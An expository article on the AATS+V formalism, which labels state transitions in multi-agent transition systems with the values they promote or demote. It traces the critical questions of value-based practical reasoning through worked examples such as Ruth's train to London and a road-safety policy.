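# Labelling state transitions with the values they promote or demote

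## Values, actions and transition systems

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Researchers who build software agents need a formal account of it, and several such accounts describe a situation as a set of states linked by actions. Some also label each transition between states with the values it promotes or demotes. Values here are things an agent acts for the sake of, such as safety, wealth or equality, rather than numbers. The best-developed model of this kind is the action-based alternating transition system with values (AATS+V), which Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon of the University of Liverpool introduced in 2007. They built it on earlier work about how people justify actions and on a transition structure from research on norms.

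### Agreeing on the facts and choosing differently

Ruth and Colin are in Liverpool. Their friend Paul is in London and plans to leave for Australia at 4.30 this afternoon, indefinitely. The 1.30 train reaches London at 4.15, but the ticket is expensive. Ruth and Colin both know all this, yet Ruth catches the train and Colin stays at home to save the money. They choose differently because Ruth cares more about friendship than wealth and Colin has the opposite preference, not because either has misread the timetable or reasoned badly.

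The story extends an example from Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, who used it to distinguish several things people call a "goal". Ruth's action is catching the train. Asked why, she might answer that she wants to be in London before 4.30, which is a direct consequence of the action. She might answer that she wants to see Paul, which is her goal in the stricter sense of the feature she wants the new situation to have. Or she might name a value by answering that friendship requires it.

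We can tell these answers apart by asking which other actions would be enough. If Ruth only needs to be in London on time, she could drive. If she wants to see Paul, she could say goodbye at Heathrow Airport instead of going into London. If friendship is what matters, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

Ruth and Colin probably could not settle their difference by learning more. The reason is what the philosopher John Searle called direction of fit, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon take as a starting point in *Value-based Argumentation*. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, so a dispute about when the train arrives has a right answer. But there are many possible futures, and in choosing an action a person tries to make the world fit what he or she wants. Searle concluded that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree, because they may have different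 values and interests. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney quote this conclusion with approval in *Justifying Practical Reasoning*. Judges also disagree without anyone taking the dissenters to be irrational. The survey by Atkinson and Bench-Capon notes that the US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018.

### From Walton's scheme to PRAS

Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to write such reasoning down as a practical syllogism. A typical modern version is "I have to be in London at 4.15; the 2.30 train will get me there; so I'll catch the 2.30." This is not a valid deduction, because a person can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be another way to get to London, or catching the train may rule out something the person would rather do, or its side effects may be bad enough to make the trip not worth it. Searle looked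 at a repair in which the agent does what is best "all things considered", but was not satisfied with it. Nobody can consider everything, and, as Atkinson and colleagues report him arguing, a ranking of what is best is more often the product of practical reasoning than something the reasoner has at the start.

Their own solution was less ambitious. They treated an argument for an action as creating a presumption in its favour, which stands until someone challenges it successfully. They took the form of such arguments from Douglas Walton's 1996 "sufficient condition scheme" for practical reasoning, in which an agent has a goal G, doing action A suffices to bring G about, and so the agent ought to do A. They treat his companion scheme, in which A is necessary for G, as the special case where no alternative exists. Walton paired his schemes with critical questions, which are standard challenges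 to any argument of that form.

Walton's G could stand for any of Ruth's three answers. Atkinson and her co-authors therefore split it into new circumstances, a goal and a value, and they added a line for the circumstances in which the agent acts. The result now goes by the name PRAS, the practical reasoning argument scheme, which is how it appears in *States, goals and values*. Line by line, with Ruth's case filled in:

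- **In circumstances R**: Ruth is in Liverpool with the price of a ticket, and Paul is still in London.
- **do action A**: catch the 1.30 train.
- **to reach new circumstances S**: Ruth is in London before 4.30, with less money than she had.
- **which achieves goal G**: Ruth has said goodbye to Paul in person.
- **and promotes value V**: friendship.

S is everything that is true after the action, whether or not the agent wants it. G is the part the agent wants, and V is the reason for wanting it. Separating G and V is useful because they vary independently. *States, goals and values* gives the example of a thirsty person who orders a lager on a hot day for the sake of happiness. In harsher conditions, the same goal of quenching thirst may serve survival, and water may be the better drink. Two people can also share a goal but want it for different reasons.

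The scheme also has a negative form: do not do A, because it would demote V. Colin uses this form when he reasons that he should not catch the train, because the fare would leave him poorer.

Some researchers have drawn the values for their models from general lists, such as the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in their survey that such lists often suit a particular problem badly. Most modellers still choose a set of values for the problem at hand, and treat that choice as part of formulating the problem.

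### Audiences and value orderings

PRAS can produce arguments for and against catching the train that are both sound, so something further has to decide between them. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation recording which attack which. In Dung's framework an attack by an accepted argument always succeeds, which suits disputes about facts but suits disputes about action poorly. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it for the sake of equality, and the other opposes the rise because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other's argument is good and still not give way.

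Bench-Capon's remedy was to add to Dung's pair a set of values, a function *val* that assigns each argument the value it promotes or defends, and a set of audiences. An audience is an ordering of the values from most to least preferred. Argument A defeats argument B for a given audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank *val*(B) above *val*(A). An attack therefore succeeds whenever the two arguments have the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. The arguments for and against catching the train attack each other, since nobody can both catch it and stay at home. For an audience that ranks friendship above wealth, the attack from the argument for staying, whose value is wealth, fails, and the argument for the train stands. For an audience with the reverse ordering, the argument for staying stands. If the audience has no preference, both attacks succeed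 and the framework gives no reason to choose.

This does not make every conclusion a matter of taste. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, works through a case from the legal literature in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin by accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. One argument holds that a person may use someone else's property to save a life; its value is life. A second attacks it on the ground that taking the insulin infringes Carla's property rights. A third attacks the second: if Hal compensates Carla, he has respected her rights. The second and third arguments share the value of property, so the third defeats the second for every audience. Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it, whether one ranks life above property or property above life. (Other writers have added arguments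 to the case that upset this result.)

Bench-Capon treats fact as if it were a value that every audience must rank first, because otherwise an audience could dismiss an inconvenient truth by preferring another value. *val* gives each argument exactly one value, which is more awkward because a single action often serves several. In *Preference-based argumentation*, Kaci and van der Torre (2008) generalised the framework to arguments that support more than one value. Users of PRAS can usually manage without this generalisation, because they can write a separate argument for each value that an action affects.

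### The transition system

For some years, people who used the scheme wrote its instances by hand. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, admit that the generation of arguments had so far been "rather ad hoc". To generate them from a formal structure, they needed one that specified the circumstances, the available actions and their results. They found it in the action-based alternating transition system (AATS) used by Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005) in *On obligations and normative ability*. That paper was about norms, understood as constraints on the actions that agents may perform in each state. Stating such constraints first requires a description of what the agents are physically able to do when no norms apply, which the AATS provides.

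An AATS with *n* agents has *n* + 7 components, ⟨Q, q₀, Ag, Ac₁, …, Acₙ, ρ, τ, Φ, π⟩:

- **Q** is a finite, non-empty set of states.
- **q₀** is the initial state, a member of Q.
- **Ag** = {1, …, *n*} is the set of agents.
- **Acᵢ** is a finite, non-empty set of actions for agent *i*. These sets are disjoint: no action belongs to two agents. If two agents can both wait, the model contains two different waiting actions.
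- **ρ**, the precondition function, gives for each action α the set ρ(α) of states in which its agent can perform it.
- **τ**, the transition function, takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state. A joint action consists of one action for each agent, performed together. The function is partial, which means that it returns nothing where the joint action is impossible.
- **Φ** is a finite, non-empty set of atomic propositions, the basic statements that can be true or false in a state.
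- **π**, the interpretation function, gives for each state the set of propositions that are true in it. The rest are false.

Ruth's afternoon is a small but complete example. The agents are Ruth (1) and Paul (2). Ruth can catch the 1.30 train or stay where she is, so Ac₁ = {*train*, *stay*}. Paul can set off at 4.30 as planned or set off early, before any train from Liverpool gets in, so Ac₂ = {*keep*, *early*}. Φ contains four propositions: *fare* (Ruth has enough money for the ticket), *ruth* (Ruth is in London), *paul* (Paul is in London) and *farewell* (Ruth has said goodbye to Paul in person). There are four states, and q₀ is the initial state.

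| State | Situation | π: what is true |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Early afternoon, Ruth in Liverpool, Paul in London | *fare*, *paul* |
| q₁ | Evening, Ruth in London after seeing Paul off | *ruth*, *farewell* |
| q₂ | Evening, Ruth in London after missing Paul | *ruth* |
| q₃ | Evening, Ruth still in Liverpool, Paul gone | *fare* |

The 1.30 train leaves only once, and Paul can set off early only while he is still in London, so ρ(*train*) = ρ(*early*) = {q₀}. The other two actions just continue what the agents were doing, and the agents can perform them in any state, so ρ(*stay*) = ρ(*keep*) = Q.

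| From | Joint action ⟨Ruth, Paul⟩ | To |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | ⟨*train*, *keep*⟩ | q₁ |
| q₀ | ⟨*train*, *early*⟩ | q₂ |
| q₀ | ⟨*stay*, *keep*⟩ | q₃ |
| q₀ | ⟨*stay*, *early*⟩ | q₃ |
| q₁, q₂ or q₃ | ⟨*stay*, *keep*⟩ | the same state |

Four states and four joint actions make sixteen pairs, and τ returns a next state for only seven of them. For instance, it returns nothing for q₃ and ⟨*train*, *keep*⟩, because the train has left by evening.

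The tables also show why transitions have to be joint actions. An arrow out of q₀ for Ruth's action *train* alone would have no definite end, because catching the train leads to q₁ if Paul keeps to his plan and to q₂ if he does not. If Ruth stays at home, she reaches q₃ whatever Paul does. An agent can therefore fully control the next state with one action and only partly control it with another, and a model with only one agent's actions on the arrows could not express this difference.

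Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in their survey that "joint" means only that the actions are simultaneous, not that the agents cooperate. Their main example is the old puzzle of the farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time. In one joint action, the farmer rows the seeds across while the dog eats the chicken.

Most of PRAS now has a counterpart in the structure. The circumstances R are the initial state q₀, and the action A is Ruth's part of ⟨*train*, *keep*⟩. The new circumstances S are the state q₁ that τ returns, and the goal G is the proposition *farewell*, which is false in q₀ and true in q₁. The value V has no counterpart, because none of the nine components records that the move from q₀ to q₁ is good for a friendship and bad for a bank balance. Colin could draw the same system with himself in Ruth's place, since he and Ruth agree about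 every state and transition.

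## How a transition gets its label

To record what a move is good or bad for, Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a set of values, V, and a valuation function, δ (delta). The function takes a start state, an end state and a value, and returns one of three signs:

δ : Q × Q × V → {+, –, =}

A plus means that the move from the start state to the end state promotes the value. A minus means that the move demotes it, and an equals sign means that the move is neutral. If V = {friendship, wealth}, Ruth might label her possible moves out of q₀ like this:

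| Move | Friendship | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ to q₁ (she sees Paul off) | + | – |
| q₀ to q₂ (she travels but misses him) | = | – |
| q₀ to q₃ (she stays in Liverpool) | = | = |

The top row means that δ(q₀, q₁, friendship) = + and δ(q₀, q₁, wealth) = –.

Unlike τ, which is partial, δ returns a sign for every pair of states and each value. Ruth's model has four states and two values, so δ has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 entries. Only twelve of these matter, because the agents can make only six of the sixteen moves: from q₀ to each evening state, and from each evening state to itself. The other twenty entries label moves that no joint action causes, such as a return from q₃ to q₀.

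The definition fixes the form of a label, but the modeller chooses the sign. Friendship gets an equals sign in the bottom row because Ruth has not said goodbye to Paul at either the start or the end. Another modeller might write a minus there because she has let her last chance pass, and that table would also satisfy the definition.

### Why the label belongs to the move

A transition's label depends on both the state it starts from and the state it reaches, so marking each state as good or bad for a value would be simpler but would not work. *States, goals and values* gives the example of reaching a state in which one has $100, which promotes wealth only if one had less than $100 before. The transition is labelled plus for someone who had $50, minus for someone who had $150, and neutral for someone who already had $100.

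A modeller could try to keep the simpler design by giving each state a score for wealth and comparing the scores. Then, if the move from one state to another promoted a value, the move back would have to demote it, and no round trip could promote the value at every step. The definition of δ does not impose these constraints. It can therefore represent a value like excitement, which a traveller may gain by leaving home and gain again by coming back. However, the formalism also has no check against a modeller mistakenly giving wealth a plus in both directions.

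In practice, the developers of the model usually compare states. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon decide whether an action promotes or demotes a value by comparing the states before and after it. They apply this rule to the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and can take Carla's. The states record whether each of them has insulin, has money and is alive.

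Hal starts alive and without insulin. If he does nothing, he dies, and the transition gets a minus for Hal's life. If he takes Carla's insulin, he is alive both before and after, so the transition gets no sign for his life. Every label in the diagram of the case is a minus. On this labelling, Hal cannot argue that taking the insulin promotes life, only that it avoids a transition that would demote life.

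### Two ways to reach the same state

The sign that δ returns depends only on the value and the states before and after the transition. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) pointed out in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning* that a transition between two given states must therefore affect a value in the same way, whichever joint action causes it.

Ruth's model contains a case of this. If she stays at home, the next state is q₃ whether Paul keeps to his plan or leaves early. Suppose she thinks staying lets Paul down if she could have seen him, but not if he had already gone. She would then want a minus for friendship on ⟨*stay*, *keep*⟩ and an equals sign on ⟨*stay*, *early*⟩. She cannot have both, because δ(q₀, q₃, friendship) is a single entry.

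The problem is more serious when people do something for its own sake. *Taking the Long View* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2014) gives the example of Tom, who enjoys fishing, and Dick, who does not. Whether Tom fishes while Dick does nothing or Dick fishes while Tom does nothing, the pair start in the same state and end in the same state, with fish. Only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. If δ returns a plus for pleasure, the label is wrong when Dick fishes, and if it returns an equals sign, the label is wrong when Tom fishes.

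Their repair was a second function, the action valuation function ε (epsilon), which labels the joint action itself. With J as the set of all joint actions, the definition is:

ε : J × V → {+, –, =}

The function ε can return a plus for pleasure when Tom fishes and an equals sign when Dick does. The function δ can still label the catch, perhaps for a value such as food. An agent has an argument for taking part in a joint action if either function returns a plus for some value.

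The paper's formal statement of PRAS requires that δ(qₓ, q_y, vᵤ) or ε(jₙ, qₓ) is +, where qₓ is the initial state. This is a slip, because ε takes a value as its second argument, not a state. Read literally, the condition on ε has no meaning, and an argument that relied on it would have no value to appeal to. A later restatement of the scheme in the paper uses ε(j, v), which agrees with the definition of ε and is presumably what was intended throughout.

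The function ε is introduced with the claim that values need to be associated with the actions of individual agents, yet it takes joint actions. This lets it account for activities that are enjoyable only in combination. Two people may like dancing together, for example, when neither would like dancing alone. But if Tom and Dick both go fishing and Dick hates it, ε has to return one sign for the pleasure of the whole outing. A modeller can avoid this problem by replacing pleasure with two values, Tom's pleasure and Dick's pleasure.

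The two functions can also give a transition opposite labels for the same value. Suppose that Dick dislikes fishing but likes eating fish. When he fishes alone, ε returns a minus for his pleasure and δ returns a plus. He then has one argument for fishing and one against it, both based on the same value, so ranking his values will not help him choose. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that such a conflict needs some other way of comparing the strength of arguments, which they leave to future work.

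### Labelling the event instead

Bench-Capon and Atkinson had already proposed a different fix in 2009, which the 2014 paper does not cite. They borrowed it from the philosopher Charles Hamblin's work on commands. A person can order that a state of affairs come about by any means, order an action regardless of its results, or order someone to bring about a state in a particular way. Bench-Capon and Atkinson observed that people also want things in each of these ways, and that a model that assigns value only to states can express only the desire for a state of affairs.

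Hamblin's account gives states and actions equal status. In the version that Bench-Capon and Atkinson use, a *state world* is a state at a particular time, and an *event world* is a joint action at a particular time. With U as the set of state worlds, W as the set of worlds of either type, and Av_Ag as the set of all the agents' values, the new valuation function is:

δ* : U × W × Av_Ag → {+, –, =}

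A labelled transition always begins in a state world. If it ends in another state world, δ* works as δ did. If it ends in an event world, the label applies to doing the action.

In the example, a man is on a station platform with no train in sight. He can read a novel he is looking forward to, read a student's draft thesis he is not looking forward to, or go to the buffet on a distant platform. The train may arrive in the meantime. The model describes a state only by whether the man is on the platform and whether the train is.

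| What he does | Train arrives? | State reached | Label for the state reached | Label for the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads thesis | No | Man on platform, no train | None | Duty + |
| Reads novel | No | Man on platform, no train | None | Enjoyment + |
| Reads thesis | Yes | Man and train on platform | Punctuality + | Duty + |
| Reads novel | Yes | Man and train on platform | Punctuality + | Enjoyment + |
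| Goes to buffet | No | Neither on platform | None | Refreshment + |
| Goes to buffet | Yes | Train on platform, man away | Punctuality – | Refreshment + |

The original δ can handle punctuality, which depends on where the man and the train end up, and refreshment, since going to the buffet is the only action that takes him off the platform. It cannot separate duty from enjoyment, because the two kinds of reading lead to the same states. When no train comes, neither kind of reading changes the state, so there is no difference between before and after on which to base a label.

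A modeller could keep δ and describe the states in more detail, for instance by adding a proposition that the man has read chapter 1 of the novel. Bench-Capon and Atkinson reject this because it multiplies the states and because it seems unnatural, since the man enjoys reading the chapter, not having read it. Each new proposition can double the number of states, so adding one for the novel and one for the thesis could turn four states into sixteen. Once the man has finished chapter 1, its proposition is true both before and after any further reading, so the modeller needs another for chapter 2.

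The 2009 function, δ*, can make finer distinctions than ε. ε gives a joint action the same label in every state, so if Tom's fishing promotes pleasure on a summer morning, it also does so in a gale. The label δ* gives an event can vary with the state in which the event begins and with the time. It can also reflect the result, because in an AATS the start state and the joint action together determine the next state. Suppose a chess player takes pride in winning with a bold sacrifice, but not in losing with one or in winning by dull play. The same pair of moves may win from one position and lose from another, but ε would have to give it the same label for pride in both. δ would have to give the same label to every route from a given position to a given win. δ* can give a plus only to the bold sacrifice that wins.

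This requires a more elaborate model, with times and durations attached to everything. A modeller who only needs to record that some activities are pleasant or unpleasant can use ε and leave the rest of the AATS unchanged.

Both repairs preserve a distinction between promoting a value through the result of an action and promoting it through the action itself. The distinction affects which replies to an argument work. Suppose the man says that he should read the thesis so that he is on the platform when the train comes. One can reply that reading the novel would keep him there just as well. If he says instead that he should read the thesis because it is his duty, that reply does not address his reason. Bench-Capon and Atkinson therefore wrote a shorter scheme for arguments about the action itself: in circumstances R, the agent should perform action A, which will promote value V. It leaves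 out new circumstances and goals, since someone who walks round the block to enjoy the sunshine may not be trying to achieve anything further.

### The published definitions compared

Readers who move between the papers will meet several definitions under nearly the same name.

| Version | Valuation functions | Size of the tuple | Separate value set for each agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, Atkinson and Bench-Capon | δ : Q × Q × Av_Ag | 2*n* + 8 | Yes |
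| 2009, Bench-Capon and Atkinson | δ as in 2007, extended to δ* : U × W × Av_Ag | Not given | Yes |
| 2014, Atkinson and Bench-Capon | δ : Q × Q × V and ε : J × V | *n* + 10 | No |
| 2016, *States, goals and values* | δ : Q × Q × V | *n* + 9 | Not in the basic definition |

The sizes follow from what each version adds to the *n* + 7 components of a plain AATS. The 2007 version adds δ and one set of values for each of the *n* agents. The 2014 version adds δ, ε and a single set of values V in place of the separate sets. The 2016 version adds only V and δ.

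The 2016 definition, the latest of these, therefore no longer includes the repair. The 2016 article does state that a label may come from the two states or from the intrinsic value of an action, a remark that the 2014 workshop version lacks. But δ still takes only two states and a value, so the remark works only if all the joint actions that link the same two states deserve the same label, which is not true for Tom and Dick. Anyone modelling a case in which it matters how an agent reaches a state needs the 2009 or the 2014 definition.

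The authors' own examples sometimes need it too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, list the labels for each joint action in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers to share a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, both get nothing. In their table, a rejected offer of half the money still promotes generosity, whereas a rejected offer of between 40 and 50 per cent does not. No money has changed hands in either case, so comparing what the players held before and after could not produce this difference. It comes from what the first player offered. (Some models replace the three signs with numbers, and the 2014 paper mentions this possibility for both δ and ε.)

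### Whose label it is

None of these functions takes the labelling agent as an argument. In 2007 Atkinson and Bench-Capon described the label as "ascribed by the agent" and gave each agent a set of values, which could overlap with other agents' sets. If two agents share a value, δ still has only one entry for that value on a given move, so if they disagree about the label, at most one of them can be right in a given model.

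*States, goals and values* describes a case in which two people label the same transition differently. Mary and Jane can each take a better job in Australia, which would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners. Both value happiness. Jane craves success, so she labels the move as promoting happiness. Mary cares more about living with her partner, so she labels it as demoting happiness. Ranking happiness above or below money would not express this disagreement, which is about what happiness requires.

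Dividing happiness into Mary's happiness and Jane's happiness would not solve the problem. Values are often divided like this for other reasons. The insulin diagram has separate labels for Hal's life and Carla's, and the tables for the Ultimatum Game distinguish the two players' money. Such names identify the person who benefits, not the person who is judging. Mary may doubt that Jane will really be happy so far from her partner. She and Jane would then give the same move different signs for Jane's happiness.

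The 2007 solution was to give each agent its own AATS. In the paper's abstract example, agent *i* recognises three propositions and has a model with eight states, while agent *k* recognises only two of them and has a model with four. Both agents have the value v₂, but the move from q₂ to q₄ promotes it in *i*'s model and demotes it in *k*'s. They also disagree about whether reaching q₂ from q₁ promotes or demotes v₁. The paper attributes this second disagreement to the third proposition, which is false in q₂. That counts against the move for *i*, but *k*'s model cannot represent it.

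Separate models let each agent keep a consistent set of labels, but they can hide why agents disagree. Mary and Jane agree about every state, action and result, so their models would differ only in a sign. Adding the agent as a fourth argument of δ would put both signs in one model but still not explain them. *States, goals and values* identifies this limitation in the original notation, where agents could disagree about which transitions promote a value but had no way to justify their labels to each other. The article replaces the table of signs with rules that each agent can state and defend.

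## Turning labels into arguments for action

An agent uses the signs the same way whether a modeller writes them in a table or derives them from rules. It looks at the transitions that leave the current state, and each plus on a transition gives the agent a possible reason to act.

### From a plus sign to an argument

In the formal version of PRAS, each line of the scheme becomes a condition on the AATS+V. Agent *i* has an argument for its action αᵢ when all of these hold:

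- **Circumstances R**: the current state is qₓ, so q₀ = qₓ.
- **Action A**: in the joint action jₙ, agent *i* performs αᵢ.
- **New circumstances S**: τ(qₓ, jₙ) = q_y.
- **Goal G**: some proposition *p* is true in one of the two states qₓ and q_y and false in the other.
- **Value V**: for some value vᵤ, δ(qₓ, q_y, vᵤ) = +.

Ruth's move from q₀ to q₁ meets the first four conditions, with *farewell* as the goal. The plus in the friendship column of her table meets the fifth and completes the argument that she should catch the train.

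In 2007 Atkinson and Bench-Capon required *p* to become true. In *Argumentation Schemes* they also let it become false, so that an agent can act to get rid of something, such as a debt. Neither version connects *p* with vᵤ. When Ruth moves from q₀ to q₁, all four propositions in her model change, so the later version turns one plus into four arguments. In one odd example, she catches the train so that Paul will leave London, for the sake of friendship. *States, goals and values* describes the poor treatment of goals as perhaps the most important limitation of the formal scheme. Some applications leave goals out, so each plus gives exactly one argument. The counts below do the same.

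The negative form differs only in that the label must be a minus and the conclusion is that agent *i* should not take part in jₙ. An equals sign gives no argument for or against taking part. Ruth's table has one plus and two minuses on the moves out of q₀, so it gives one argument for catching the train and two against, one for each thing Paul might do. It gives no argument for staying at home, so Colin, who has the same labels, can defend his choice only by arguing against the train.

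### Finding arguments by query

Once the arguments are conditions on a model, a program can search for them. Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, wrote such a program in Prolog and tried it on a model of UK road safety policy. In the current state there are too many road deaths, many motorists speed, and privacy is respected. The government can introduce speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing, and motorists can slow down or carry on as before. A third agent, Nature, determines whether deaths fall, to represent outcomes that the rest of the model leaves open. The values are life, compliance with the law, the government's budget and freedom.

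| Joint action | Government | Motorists | Road deaths | Life | Compliance | Budget | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j₀ | Does nothing | Keep speeding | Unchanged | = | = | = | = |
| j₁ | Cameras | Keep speeding | Unchanged | = | = | + | – |
| j₂ | Cameras | Slow down | Fall | + | + | = | – |
| j₃ | Cameras | Slow down | Unchanged | = | + | = | – |
| j₄ | Education | Slow down | Fall | + | + | – | = |
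| j₅ | Education | Keep speeding | Fall | + | = | – | = |

Deaths fall in j₅ although motorists keep speeding, because the modellers assume that education makes them better able to control their cars at speed.

The program stores each transition with a list of the values it promotes and a list of those it demotes. A query for an argument finds a transition with at least one promoted value and returns the action, the two states and the value. If the user leaves all of these open, the query returns every positive argument in the model, seven in total for these six transitions. If the user fixes the action as introducing cameras, it returns four. Wyner, Wardeh and colleagues (2012), in *A Model-Based Critique Tool for Policy Deliberation*, rebuilt the program as a web-based tool that stores the model in a database and uses SQL queries to find both the arguments and the objections to them. A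 citizen proposes a policy, and the tool criticises it from the government's point of view.

One of the seven arguments is that the government should introduce cameras to promote its budget. It comes from j₁, in which motorists ignore the cameras and presumably pay many fines, while their death rate stays the same. The argument meets every condition, so it stands until a critic challenges it.

### Three stages of reasoning

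Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide practical reasoning into three stages, and each critical question belongs to one of them.

The first stage is problem formulation, in which the agents decide which propositions, actions and values matter and what the actions do. This stage produces the AATS+V, including its labels. In the second stage, epistemic reasoning, the agents work out which state they are in and which joint action their own choice will lead to. In the third, choice of action, they generate the arguments and decide between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this process with a court, which first rules on what evidence is relevant and admissible, then settles the facts, and then turns to points of law.

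Agents who agree about the first two stages will generate the same arguments, so only their rankings of the values can still divide them.

The order also determines what a critic needs in order to object. Eight of the seventeen questions belong to problem formulation, and each points to a difference between two agents' models. An agent that generates an argument from its own model will never find that the argument fails one of these eight, because the model already meets the conditions. The seven questions about the choice of action, however, are supposed to produce objections even when everyone uses the same model.

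### What the critical questions do to labels

The table groups the questions by their effect on labels.

| Effect on labels | Question | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a label | CQ4: Does achieving the goal promote the value? | Formulation |
| Disputes the value | CQ16: Is the value a legitimate one? | Formulation |
| Builds an argument from other labels | CQ7: Would another action promote the same value? | Choice |
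| | CQ8: Does a side effect demote the same value? | Choice |
| | CQ9: Does a side effect demote a different value? | Choice |
| | CQ10: Does the action promote a different value as well? | Choice |
| | CQ11: Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? | Choice |
| Leaves labels alone | CQ1: Are the circumstances as stated? | Epistemic |
| | CQ2: Does the action have the stated consequences? | Formulation |
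| | CQ3: Do those consequences include the goal? | Formulation |
| | CQ5: Would another action have the same consequences? | Choice |
| | CQ6: Would another action achieve the same goal? | Choice |
| | CQ12: Are the circumstances possible? | Formulation |
| | CQ13: Is the action possible? | Formulation |
| | CQ14: Are the consequences possible? | Formulation |
| | CQ15: Can anyone achieve the goal? | Formulation |
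| | CQ17: Will the other agents do their part? | Epistemic |

The formal conditions below are for the questions that involve labels. The argument under attack is for the joint action jₙ, which leads from qₓ to q_y and promotes the value vᵤ. v_w is any other value, and jₘ is any other joint action, which leads from qₓ to q_z.

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| CQ4 | δ(qₓ, q_y, vᵤ) is not + |
| CQ4b (stronger form) | δ(qₓ, q_y, vᵤ) = – |
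| CQ16 | vᵤ is not in V |
| CQ7 | δ(qₓ, q_z, vᵤ) = + |
| CQ8 | some proposition other than *p* is true in q_y, and δ(qₓ, q_y, vᵤ) = – |
| CQ9 | δ(qₓ, q_y, v_w) = – |
| CQ10 | δ(qₓ, q_y, v_w) = + |
| CQ11 | δ(qₓ, q_y, vᵤ) = + and δ(qₓ, q_z, v_w) = + |

Suppose a minister claims that speed cameras promote freedom because people can cycle without fear on safer roads. A critic who replies that people are no freer than before is using CQ4. One who replies that surveillance makes them less free is using the stronger form, CQ4b. Either objection, if right, defeats the minister's argument, but the second also gives the critic an argument against the cameras, since a minus supports the negative form of PRAS.

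CQ16 has a wider effect, because it removes a value and every label for it. A critic might use it against the argument that cameras raise money, on the ground that revenue is not a proper reason for a safety policy. But deleting the budget column also deletes the two minuses on education. Those are the only labels that count against education, so the critic would remove every objection to it, perhaps without meaning to.

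CQ9 is the simplest of the questions that build on other labels. An opponent uses the minus label on the transition to object that cameras demote freedom. CQ10 uses a favourable label on the same transition and, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon note, questions the justification rather than the action. An opponent might say that the government wants cameras to make people obey the law and talks about saving lives because that sounds better. Bench-Capon and Atkinson see a more cooperative use for such arguments, since people who care about different values can agree on an action for different reasons.

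CQ7 and CQ11 concern alternative actions, but their formal conditions are looser than their wording. Both require only that the *joint* action differ, even if the agent who has to choose does the same thing. For example, one argument for cameras is that j₂ promotes compliance. The joint action j₃ also promotes compliance, so it meets the condition for CQ7, but the government introduces cameras in j₃ too. A real alternative would also have to change what the government does.

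The formal condition for CQ11 also does not check that one action rules out the other. An earlier version, in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning* (2006), required that neither action be possible after the other. The AATS version compares two transitions from the same state, so it also counts an action that the agent could still perform afterwards. Checking for this requires looking more than one step ahead, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon later did with a new set of schemes, NPR.

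CQ5, one of the questions that do not challenge the labels, points out another route between the same two states. Since δ gives every such route the same labels, this provides no reason to prefer the alternative unless the model also labels actions. CQ6 concerns other ways to achieve the goal. In 2007, its condition mistakenly required the alternative to reach the same state, so it found only what CQ5 had already found. *Argumentation Schemes* corrects this by letting the alternative end in a different state.

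CQ1 changes no label but can make one irrelevant, because a label on a transition from qₓ does not apply to an agent in another state. Formally, CQ1 requires that q₀ is not qₓ and that the agent cannot perform αᵢ in q₀. Wyner and colleagues observe that a critic may instead mean that the action is possible but will have other results. For example, if motorists already obey the speed limits, the government can still install cameras, but doing so cannot promote compliance. Wyner and colleagues' program treats the objection as fatal only when the action is impossible, and otherwise gives a warning.

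### An objection that one sign cannot express

A critic who uses CQ8 claims that an action will damage the value it is meant to serve. Suppose Ruth has promised to cook dinner for another friend, Anna, this evening. If she catches the train for the sake of friendship, she lets Anna down. People often make this kind of objection, and it belongs in the list.

But the formal condition can never be met within one model. PRAS gives Ruth her argument only if δ(q₀, q₁, friendship) is +, while CQ8 succeeds only if the same entry is –. The condition mentions a second proposition, which here might be that Anna has had no dinner. This does not help, because δ gives one sign to the whole move from q₀ to q₁, not separate signs to Paul's farewell and Anna's dinner. *Argumentation Schemes* restates the condition without changing it.

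Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example for CQ8 relies on two models. Agent *k* proposes an action because it promotes v₁ in *k*'s model, and agent *i* objects because it demotes v₁ in *i*'s. CQ4b already covers this dispute about a label, since anything that satisfies the condition for CQ8 also satisfies the one for CQ4b. Yet CQ8 belongs to the third stage, when the agents should have settled their labels. The web tool avoids the problem in a similar way, because the citizen names the value and the database supplies the sign. Wyner and colleagues treat a minus on the intended value as the most serious kind of side effect and call such a policy "self defeating".

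CQ8 served a purpose in the 2006 version, which had no transition system. Atkinson and Bench-Capon attached a number to each pair of a value and a desire. The number was positive if satisfying the desire promotes the value, negative if it demotes it, and zero if it does neither. Ruth's wish to see Paul could have a positive number for friendship, while an evening without Anna had a negative one. An agent could argue from the first and a critic from the second without contradiction. When they moved the sign from the desire to the transition, they kept CQ8, but the objection no longer had a basis.

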